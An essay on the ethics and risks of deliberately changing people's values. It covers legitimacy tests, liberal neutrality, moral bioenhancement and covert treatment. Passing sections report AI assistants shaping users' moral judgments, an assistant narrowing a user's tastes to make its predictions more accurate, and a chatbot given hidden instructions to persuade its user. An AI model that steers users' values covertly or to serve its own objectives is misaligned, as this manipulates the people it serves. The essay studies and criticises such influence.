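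The builders of a tool for shaping values need to consider everyone who might control it during its lifetime. If a fanatical party has a 2% chance of taking power each year, the chance that it does so at least once in 30 years is about 45%.

People who run a program to change values can also become its targets later. In 1957 the Chinese Communist Party labeled more than 550,000 people "rightists" and sent large numbers of them to reform themselves through labor. Many had only accepted the party's invitation to criticize it. Deng Xiaoping, a senior official, directed much of the campaign. During the Cultural Revolution a decade later, Mao's followers denounced Deng as a "capitalist roader" and sent him to work in a tractor factory. After about twenty years, the party cleared nearly all of the "rightists".

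The Bingham Centre's commission recommends that emergency counter-terrorism laws expire unless parliament renews them. Bans on organizations would also expire after five years unless renewed, according to The Independent's *Major review finds current definition of terrorism is too broad*. Such deadlines help remove forgotten laws, but a fanatical party with a majority could vote to renew the laws it wanted. Spreading control among many schools, broadcasters and local authorities is a better defense against such a party, because it would have to take over more institutions.

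The same caution should apply to records. British police keep data on Prevent referrals for six years after closing a case, and longer if they have a policing reason. At around 7,000 referrals a year, that would be about 42,000 files, many of them about teenagers. An earlier review suggested a shorter period, but officials decided that the risks outweighed the benefits. Anderson stresses that a referral shouldn't normally affect anyone's education or career, but that depends on later governments following the same rules.

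### Losing the people who might object

The four settlers who protested against slavery in 1688 belonged to a small religious minority, the Quakers. If a government had made everyone in Pennsylvania share the planner's religion, it would have removed some of the first people to notice what was wrong with his values. Even a campaign that promotes mostly good values can do this harm, because later generations need people who still see things differently.

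The harm can outlast the policy. In 1923 the US Supreme Court struck down the laws that restricted foreign languages in private schools. Fouka notes that most church schools didn't bring German back, and that the number of high school students learning it never returned to its prewar level. The laws weren't the only cause, since wartime hostility had made German unpopular everywhere. But lifting a ban doesn't return teachers who have found other work to the classroom, or get parents who have stopped speaking the language at home to start again.

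A less varied society would correct fewer mistakes. Suppose that, in the earlier example, it corrected only 40% of bad changes instead of 80%. With a 70% chance of being right, and gain and loss both 100, the revisable change would be worth 56 − 18 = 38, slightly less than the permanent change at 40. Even a law that is formally easy to repeal may stay in place because fewer people are left who would ask for its repeal.

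Trying new lessons in a few regions, and leaving other schools free to teach differently, would preserve some of this variety, but also some bad values. A society can tolerate those values more easily in a strict sect that keeps to itself than in a movement that is arming itself to abolish everyone else's way of life.

### Influence that nobody planned

AI assistants may now be shaping values on a large scale without anyone intending it. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, from between December 12 and 19, 2025. One version of Claude filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger version rated the rest on a scale of none, mild, moderate and severe. When the researchers compared its ratings with human ones, more than 95% were within one step.

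For values, the researchers measured how far users let the assistant make moral judgments for them. In a moderate case, a user regularly asks it who is right or whether he is a good person. Severe cases, in which a user systematically relies on it for moral judgment, made up between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. The researchers also looked for conversations that could distort users' beliefs about reality or lead them to let the assistant make their personal decisions. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least one of these three problems at a moderate or severe level, compared with under 1% of those about software.

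These rates measure how often influence was possible. Sharma and colleagues detected no conversations in which a user had made a value judgment that was false to their own values, but they found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of actions that went against the user's values in 0.018%. However, their method could detect a distorted value judgment only if the user recognized it and said so in the same conversation. Someone whose values had changed would have no reason to complain. The study is therefore good evidence that some people let an AI judge for them, but it doesn't show that their values changed.

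A chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would still have at least 10,000 severe cases involving values daily. Users almost always asked for the moral verdicts and rarely argued with them. They also gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion. Since companies train assistants partly on what users like, an assistant could learn to give moral verdicts without anyone having chosen that. If millions of people took their verdicts from the same assistant, their moral judgments might also become more alike.

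An obvious weakness of the study is that its two lead researchers worked at Anthropic and used Claude to rate Claude. They found that moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but only in conversations that users chose to submit as feedback, and they don't know why.

Sharma and colleagues want assistants to help people work out their own values instead of supplying good ones. This leaves more room for variety, but it isn't neutral, because it favors what Schwartz calls self-direction over conformity and tradition. A user who thinks morality means obeying his church may not want to be encouraged to look inside himself.

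### Whether leaving values alone is safer

A supporter of deliberate value change can reply that something is always influencing people's values. Advertisers, governments, churches and now chatbots shape what people want, and so do wars and economic slumps. Schools do too, since they have to teach in some language and tell some version of history. All these influences will continue even if people who worry about the long-term future don't try to change values.

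Bringing back a suppressed language changes what the next generation wants, even if the government thinks it is only undoing an earlier interference. After the Franco dictatorship ended, for example, schools in Catalonia began teaching in Catalan again. Fouka cites research finding that this made people identify more with the cause of Catalan independence and vote more for Catalanist parties. School language policies don't always cause a backlash. In a set of lecture slides, Fouka (2023) lists Catalonia and nineteenth-century France among the places where such policies succeeded in making people more alike.

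The reply shows that doing nothing isn't neutral, although the reversibility example gave it a value of zero. If other influences would make the future worse by 20, a program that kept values as they are would be worth 20. But the reply doesn't show that one more campaign would do any good. Advertisers, churches and parties promote different values, which leaves people with alternatives. A state differs because it can make attendance compulsory and remove teachers who disagree, and Canada's schools show how long a state's mistakes can last.

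A government that distrusts an existing influence on people's values can also weaken it without choosing a value to replace it. Since 1980, Quebec has banned most commercial advertising aimed at children under 13. Companies have one less way to shape what those children want, while parents, friends and teachers still influence them. But the government still has to decide which influence to limit, and officials could stretch a rule against harmful influence to cover dissent as easily as they could stretch a rule against extremism.

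## Which ways of changing values are legitimate

A campaign to change people's values could wrong the people it changes even if it provoked no backlash and stayed out of fanatics' hands. Suppose a prison doctor secretly gives a violent racist a drug that makes him gentle. After his release his neighbors are safer, and he says he has never been happier. Many people would still think the doctor had wronged him, though they would have no complaint against a cellmate who had argued him out of his racism. Defending premise 5 therefore requires a way to distinguish the doctor's method from the cellmate's that doesn't depend on their results.

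### Two kinds of mistake

In *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, AI safety researcher Nora Ammann starts from three premises: human values are malleable, some changes to them are unproblematic while others aren't, and AI systems can increasingly affect how they change. People who build such systems can therefore make the mistake of causing illegitimate changes or of preventing legitimate ones. Governments, churches and families can make both mistakes without AI.

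Ammann supports the first premise by pointing out that people keep meeting situations they have never considered, and that nobody starts life with a view on all of them. A skeptic could reply that people's underlying values stay fixed and only the means change. A man who learns to love poetry, for example, may have found a new source of the pleasure he always wanted. Ammann answers that anyone can invent a deeper, fixed value to explain any change, so the reply is uninformative.

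Legitimacy, as Ammann uses the word, depends on how a change came about and not on whether the new values are better. She gives the example of three people who come to love jazz. Daniel suspects that he is missing something and goes to concerts for weeks until he enjoys them. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure on its members. Finley watches videos chosen by a recommendation system and becomes obsessed. All three end up with the same taste, so the taste can't be the problem in Elsa's case. Ammann thinks the difference is that Daniel directed the process himself and could have slowed, stopped or redirected it at any point, while Elsa largely couldn't. Finley is somewhere in between.

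The first mistake can happen without bad intentions. *4. Risks from causing illegitimate value change (performative predictors)* describes an AI assistant that has to guess what its user wants to eat. It could guess more accurately by narrowing his tastes until he always asks for a burger and fries.

The second mistake, preventing a legitimate change, is easier to overlook because the victim's values stay the same. Ammann borrows an argument from John Stuart Mill, the nineteenth-century liberal, that people have often been wrong about what matters and so need room to change their minds. She also draws on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's idea of "value collapse". Once a school measures learning by grade averages, pupils and teachers pay less attention to curiosity or wisdom, which the averages leave out, and so have less chance of coming to value them more. A program against extremism could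 also make this mistake. If a young man converts to a strict, peaceful faith after years of reading, he has directed the change himself, so on Ammann's account officials would be wrong to stop him.

Ammann accepts that her standard would forbid pressing a button that made everyone in the world peaceful, unless the process allowed people to back out. Someone who thinks war could end civilization may find that absurd. She answers that people who give up on legitimacy risk much worse fates. She describes her account as a starting point that still needs testing against cases from parenting and education.

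### Five tests, and where they fail

One of several tests philosophers have proposed that overlap with Ammann's is whether the method is open. A teacher can tell her class why she chose a book, but a subliminal message works only if nobody notices it. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) cites an argument by Colburn that hidden influence interferes with autonomy because people who are unaware of it can't correctly understand why they have the preference. But openness isn't enough to make influence acceptable, since guards in a re-education camp may announce exactly what they are doing. It isn't always necessary either, since a father who reads to his daughter every night seldom explains that he hopes to make her love books. A fairer test is whether the influence would still work if its target found out about it.

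Another test is whether the person changes in response to reasons. Franklin and colleagues cite the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who counts an influence as manipulative if it doesn't engage people's capacity for reflective choice. Similarly, *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement* argues that treatments that act on moral emotions undermine a patient's self-determination even if he agrees to them, because they bypass his reasoning and leave him passive. It contrasts them with therapy and adult education, which usually demand real effort from him.

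Yet many welcome changes don't begin with an argument. A man may become kinder after nursing a dying friend, and he might struggle to name a reason that persuaded him. Arguments can also manipulate. False claims can persuade as well as true ones, as they did in experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, so a person can feel that he is weighing reasons while someone feeds him falsehoods.

Consent works well in medicine, where a patient usually knows what she wants from an operation, but someone who agrees to a change in her values can't fully know what life will be like with the new ones. Consent also means little under pressure, as when a prisoner agrees to a course because he wants to go home. Young children can't consent at all, although their upbringing shapes their values more than anything later does. Their parents can consent for them, but the parents may be fanatics. The philosopher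 Joel Feinberg proposed in 1980 that children have a "right to an open future", meaning that adults should keep important choices available until the child can make them. That rules out some upbringings, such as one that leaves a girl unable to read, but no upbringing can keep every future open.

The ability to resist or reverse a change is central to Ammann's account. It protects people against mistakes, but some people reasonably want a change they can't undo. An addict may ask a clinic to hold him for a month even if he begs to leave, much as Parfit's young Russian asked his wife to ignore his older self. A change can also pass this test when it shouldn't. Elsa may be free to leave the cult any evening, but that freedom does her little good if the cult has removed her wish to leave.

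The last test is whether people endorse the change afterward. Later approval is a poor guide to both outcomes and methods, because the policy that changes people's values can also produce the approval. Elsa, for example, may be grateful to the cult. A stricter test is whether she still approves after learning about the drugs and the pressure. A careless cult would fail this test unless it had also taught her to approve of the drugs.

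A researcher commenting on Ammann's post suggests judging an AI's influence by the values the person would have had without it, to get around the problem of manufactured approval. We would then judge the cult without using the values it taught. But the standard would also count against good changes that a person would never have made alone. It doesn't work for parents either, because nobody can say what a child would have valued with no upbringing.

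### Preferences about how preferences form

Franklin and colleagues suggest letting people's own wishes about change settle part of the question. A meta-preference is a preference about which preferences to have, such as a man's wish to be rid of his racist reactions. A "preference-change preference" is about how one's preferences change. The same man might welcome a book or a long argument with a friend but refuse hypnosis, even if hypnosis worked better.

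The idea has the advantage of not imposing one philosopher's favorite method on everybody. Franklin and colleagues point out that even the standard of ideal reflection assumes a preference for calm thought, while some people feel most themselves when their emotions are strong. One believer may want to grow through prayer and a teacher's authority, and another through debate. A company that makes chatbots could ask users in advance which kinds of influence they accept.

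But a fanatic may want his leader to form his values and may regard any exposure to doubt as an assault. If his wishes about how his values change were decisive, nobody could legitimately try to persuade him. Those wishes should carry some weight in deciding what others may do to his mind, but much less in deciding whether he may buy explosives or keep his children out of school. Such wishes are also shaped by earlier influences. A girl whose parents taught her to obey may prefer to take her values from authority because of that teaching. Franklin and colleagues themselves add that a weak meta-preference shouldn't automatically override a strong ordinary preference.

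### Four cases

The tests give different results for four hypothetical ways of changing values: a compulsory civics course for fourteen-year-olds that includes open debate; a prison deradicalization course that can lead to earlier release; a chatbot with hidden instructions to change its user's mind, like the one Teng and colleagues used in Hong Kong; and a drug that a government secretly puts in the water supply.

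| Case | Open method | Response to reasons | Consent | Can resist or reverse | Approval afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civics lesson | Yes | Mostly | No | Yes, if pupils may disagree without penalty | Likely, but partly a product of the lesson |
| Prison course | Yes | Mostly | Doubtful | In private, yes; in public, at a cost | Unreliable while release depends on it |
| Persuasive chatbot | No | Partly, since its arguments may be one-sided or false | To a chat, but not to persuasion | Yes, but the user sees no need to | Possible |
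| Secret drug | No | No | No | No | Likely |

Most people accept civics lessons, so consent can't be necessary in every case. The secret drug does well only on approval afterward, so such approval can't be sufficient. Beyond that, the table doesn't give a general rule. Openness and the chance to disagree separate the lessons from the drug better than the other tests do. They also help people notice when the organizers have chosen the wrong values.

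Small design changes would improve two of the cases. If the prison judged the men only on their conduct, they could say in class what they really thought. If the chatbot announced its aim and offered the best arguments on the other side, the user would at least know he was in a debate.

Some writers think the state may go further with dangerous offenders. According to *Biomedical moral enhancement for psychopaths*, the idea of forcing treatment on psychopaths seems especially compelling because the state already punishes them. But a prisoner can still think his sentence is unjust, and a treatment that changed his values might take that ability away. Permission to punish him therefore doesn't imply permission to force such a treatment on him.

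### What a state may promote

A civics lesson also raises the question of whether the state may promote values, because a government chooses its content and compels attendance. In *Political Liberalism*, Rawls defended a version of liberal neutrality, the view that the state shouldn't try to favor one idea of a good life over others. He thought a government, which uses everyone's power and money, should justify its basic rules by reasons that all reasonable citizens could accept. He required the state's aims to be neutral, but thought neutral effects were impossible.

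Joseph Raz rejected neutrality in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). He thought governments should help people to lead good lives and discourage worthless ones, a position known as perfectionism. In his view, choosing for oneself is valuable only if one chooses something worthwhile, so a state should make sure that worthwhile options exist, for example by supporting the arts. But he opposed using coercion against bad choices that harm nobody, and he objected to manipulation because it distorts how people form their goals. His view would therefore rule out drugging people to change their tastes, even if the new tastes were for something worthwhile.

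Both philosophers would let a state oppose a movement that is preparing to kill people. They would disagree more about a peaceful man who is absolutely certain of his creed and despises everyone outside it. Rawls's state would have to respect his certainty as long as he respected other people's rights. A perfectionist state could try to make him more open-minded, perhaps by paying for exchanges between schools of different faiths. Althaus and his co-authors regard certainty as dangerous, so a neutral state could not address part of what worries them. But perfectionism relies on officials to know which lives are good, and officials can feel sure that they know and still be wrong, as those who ran Canada's boarding schools were.

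Children complicate the dispute, because somebody has to shape their values. Rawls wanted schools to teach pupils their constitutional rights, including that leaving a religion isn't a crime, and to encourage the virtues that cooperation requires. He didn't want schools to teach that an independent, self-chosen life is best. He admitted that even modest civic lessons might draw some children away from their parents' faith, and thought society might have to accept this with regret.

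In *Democratic Education* (1987), Amy Gutmann divides authority over children among parents, citizens and professional teachers, because she trusts none of them with all of it. She would let democratic majorities teach shared values, including toleration, as long as they don't use schools to stifle rational discussion of different ways of life or exclude any child who can be educated. Japan's prewar lessons in devotion to the emperor stifle such discussion, while lessons in which pupils discuss the news can allow it.

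Parents may still see an open discussion as an attack. In the 1980s, fundamentalist Christian families in Hawkins County, Tennessee, objected to schoolbooks that introduced their children to other religions and outlooks. A federal appeals court ruled against them in 1987, reasoning that reading about a belief doesn't force anyone to hold it. Gutmann sides with the schools. But the parents had a point, because presenting their faith as one option among many conflicts with what they believe about it. Civic education can't be neutral toward people who reject discussion itself, but it can leave them free to say so and to teach their children something different at home.

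### The freedom to do wrong

Some philosophers accept schooling but object to treatments that would make people more moral. Harris (2010), in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, starts from a line in Milton's *Paradise Lost*, in which God says that he made man "sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". Harris argues that people who know what is good must be free to choose whether to do it. If a treatment made wrongdoing impossible, doing right would no longer be a choice, and "there is no virtue in doing what you must". He hopes he would choose freedom over survival but admits he might lack the courage.

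Harris counts upbringing, education and wide reading as moral enhancement and welcomes them. Prejudice usually includes false claims about the people it targets, which evidence can correct. A drug might be too crude a way to reduce prejudice, because it could weaken strong aversions in general. If someone tortures a person you love, your loathing of the torturer is part of your love for the victim, and such a drug could weaken that loathing too.

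Persson and Savulescu, who proposed such treatments, reply in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* with a dilemma. If people can be free even when prior causes fully determine what they do, a treatment that causes them to do what they think good more often leaves them as free as before. If freedom instead requires that nothing fully determines their choices, that freedom would keep any treatment from being fully effective.

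The dilemma is a good defense of treatments for weakness of will, which help people do what they already think is right. It doesn't defend treatments that change what people think is right, which are the ones that would matter for fanatics. A fanatic who always did what he thought was good would be more dangerous than one who sometimes lost his nerve. The argument also seems too broad, since it could equally show that brainwashing leaves people free.

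In *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, Persson and Savulescu say they think women in general have a greater capacity for sympathy than men. They argue that since nobody believes this makes women less free, increasing men's sympathy to the same level needn't make men less free either. Harris later agreed that it wouldn't. Thomas Douglas, whose earlier work Harris had criticized, adds in *Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation* that people can have the capacity to be moral and still need help using it, since temptation so often gets in the way.

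Harris's objection also depends on whether a measure acts on conduct or on motives, a distinction that *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle* draws. Someone could lose the power to do wrong and keep every bad motive. A bank vault does this to most thieves without making honesty worthless. A treatment that made kindness easier would leave more freedom to do wrong than the vault does. *Moral Enhancement Using Non-invasive Brain Stimulation* suggests that such a treatment is more realistic, because the evidence so far makes it unlikely that stimulation could make immoral acts impossible. The objection is therefore strongest against a treatment that would leave people unable to do wrong, or even to want to.

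### Treating people in secret

In *Compulsory Moral Bioenhancement Should Be Covert* (2019), Parker Crutchfield argues that if moral treatment ought to be compulsory, it ought also to be secret. He assumes that the treatment is safe, effective and necessary to prevent "ultimate harm", meaning the end of humanity or an existence too miserable to be worth living. It would then be a public health measure like vaccination or quarantine, and officials could add it to the water supply or to childhood vaccines.

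Crutchfield compares an open program with a secret one by the standards of public health ethics. He argues that some people will refuse an open program, so the danger will remain greater and the state will have to fine, exclude or imprison them. Rich people may pay the fines, and anyone who gives in will suffer from knowing what has happened. He concludes that a secret program does better on welfare, liberty, equality and fairness, but concedes that an open one does better on transparency and perhaps on trust and solidarity.

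He even thinks secrecy is better for autonomy, which he takes to require that people embrace their values as their own. A man who knows that a drug made him kind may feel that the kindness isn't really his. If he doesn't know, nothing stops him from embracing it.

On this argument, successful deception is a form of respect. By the same reasoning, Elsa's cult would do less damage to her autonomy if it hid the drugs better. Crutchfield's claim about liberty has a similar problem. John Locke imagined a man carried, asleep, into a locked room with someone he has longed to see. He wakes and gladly stays, but he isn't free to leave. A person who doesn't know he is taking a drug can't refuse it. The state therefore doesn't need to punish him, but it has taken away his choice more completely than a fine would.

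Austin-Eames (2023), in *Should Moral Bioenhancement Be Covert?*, likewise argues that people can dissent only if they know about the program. He adds that Crutchfield needs to show by how much secrecy would reduce the danger, not just that it would. About 3% of people in the UK refused a Covid-19 vaccine in the summer of 2021. Disguising it as a flu vaccine might have got them to take it, but Austin-Eames thinks such a small gain wouldn't have justified the damage to public trust if anyone had found out.

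The comparison is less reassuring when a single attacker could cause a catastrophe, because he might be among those who refuse. But a careful plotter who suspected a secret program could drink bottled water and avoid vaccines, so it might not reach him either. Crutchfield also assumes that the treatment is safe and effective, which leaves out one of the main drawbacks of secrecy. Officials could be wrong about the treatment, and patients who don't know they are taking a drug can't report its effects.

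Alexander Zambrano objected that the program fails the conditions under which public health measures may restrict liberty, and that secrecy undermines autonomy more than openness does. Crutchfield rejected both points in *It is better to be ignorant of our moral enhancement* (2019). He had recognized from the start, however, that anyone who finds secret treatment unacceptable could use his argument to conclude that compulsory treatment is unacceptable too. In *Moral Enhancement and the Public Good* (2021), he instead argues that treatment should be both compulsory and secret. According to *The epidemiology of moral bioenhancement*, Persson and Savulescu have moved away from compulsory treatment for everyone.

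### Lewis on those who shape later generations

Persson and Savulescu ended their 2008 article with the "Deplorable Word", a curse from C. S. Lewis's stories for children that kills everyone except the speaker. They suggested that humanity might have to engineer itself so that nobody could, or would want to, say it. But Lewis himself warned against that kind of engineering in *The Abolition of Man*, a book based on lectures he gave in 1943.

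Lewis argued that what people call humanity's power over nature is really the power of some people over others, with nature as the instrument. He thought this was also true between generations. Each generation shapes the next, but also resists what the previous one tried to make of it. If one generation learned to make its descendants whatever it pleased, all later people would be weaker, even if they inherited wonderful machines, because that generation would also have decided how they would want to use them. Within that generation, a few hundred planners, whom Lewis called the Conditioners, would hold the power.

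C. S. Lewis thought earlier teachers were different because they obeyed the morality they taught, which he called the Tao (Chinese for "the Way") and believed all the great traditions shared. He compared them to grown birds teaching young ones to fly, and the new teachers to poultry-keepers who raise birds for purposes the birds know nothing about. The Conditioners, his name for the planners who would shape later generations' values, would decide what kind of conscience to produce, so no conscience could guide them. They would be left with their natural impulses, which would then govern everyone else too.

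That last step is weak. A planner who could increase or reduce compassion in others might still act from compassion, just as a doctor who can cause pain may hate causing it. But the argument about power doesn't depend on that step. Even if every Conditioner were kind, later generations would have no way to object, which is much of why value lock-in is frightening.

No upbringing fully escapes Lewis's charge about power, because no child chooses who raises her. He would say that traditional upbringing escapes the rest of the charge, since parents live by the values they pass on. The Imperial Rescript on Education shows why that isn't enough. Its official English version also called its teaching "the Way", and described it as infallible for all ages and true in all places. Many of the teachers who drilled boys with bayonets must have believed this, so they were passing on their own values when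 they taught the boys to die for the emperor.

Upbringings differ in how much power any one person or office has over the child. Parents compete with friends, teachers, books and the child's own temperament, and most children end up disagreeing with them about something. A ministry that writes every textbook has fewer competitors, and one that could also adjust the pupils' brains might have none. The reformers of 1947 had great power over Japan's schools, but pupils who were ten that year were 69 when the Diet replaced the reformers' education law in 2006. In the meantime, their generation could vote, argue and stand for office, and could have kept the law or changed it sooner.
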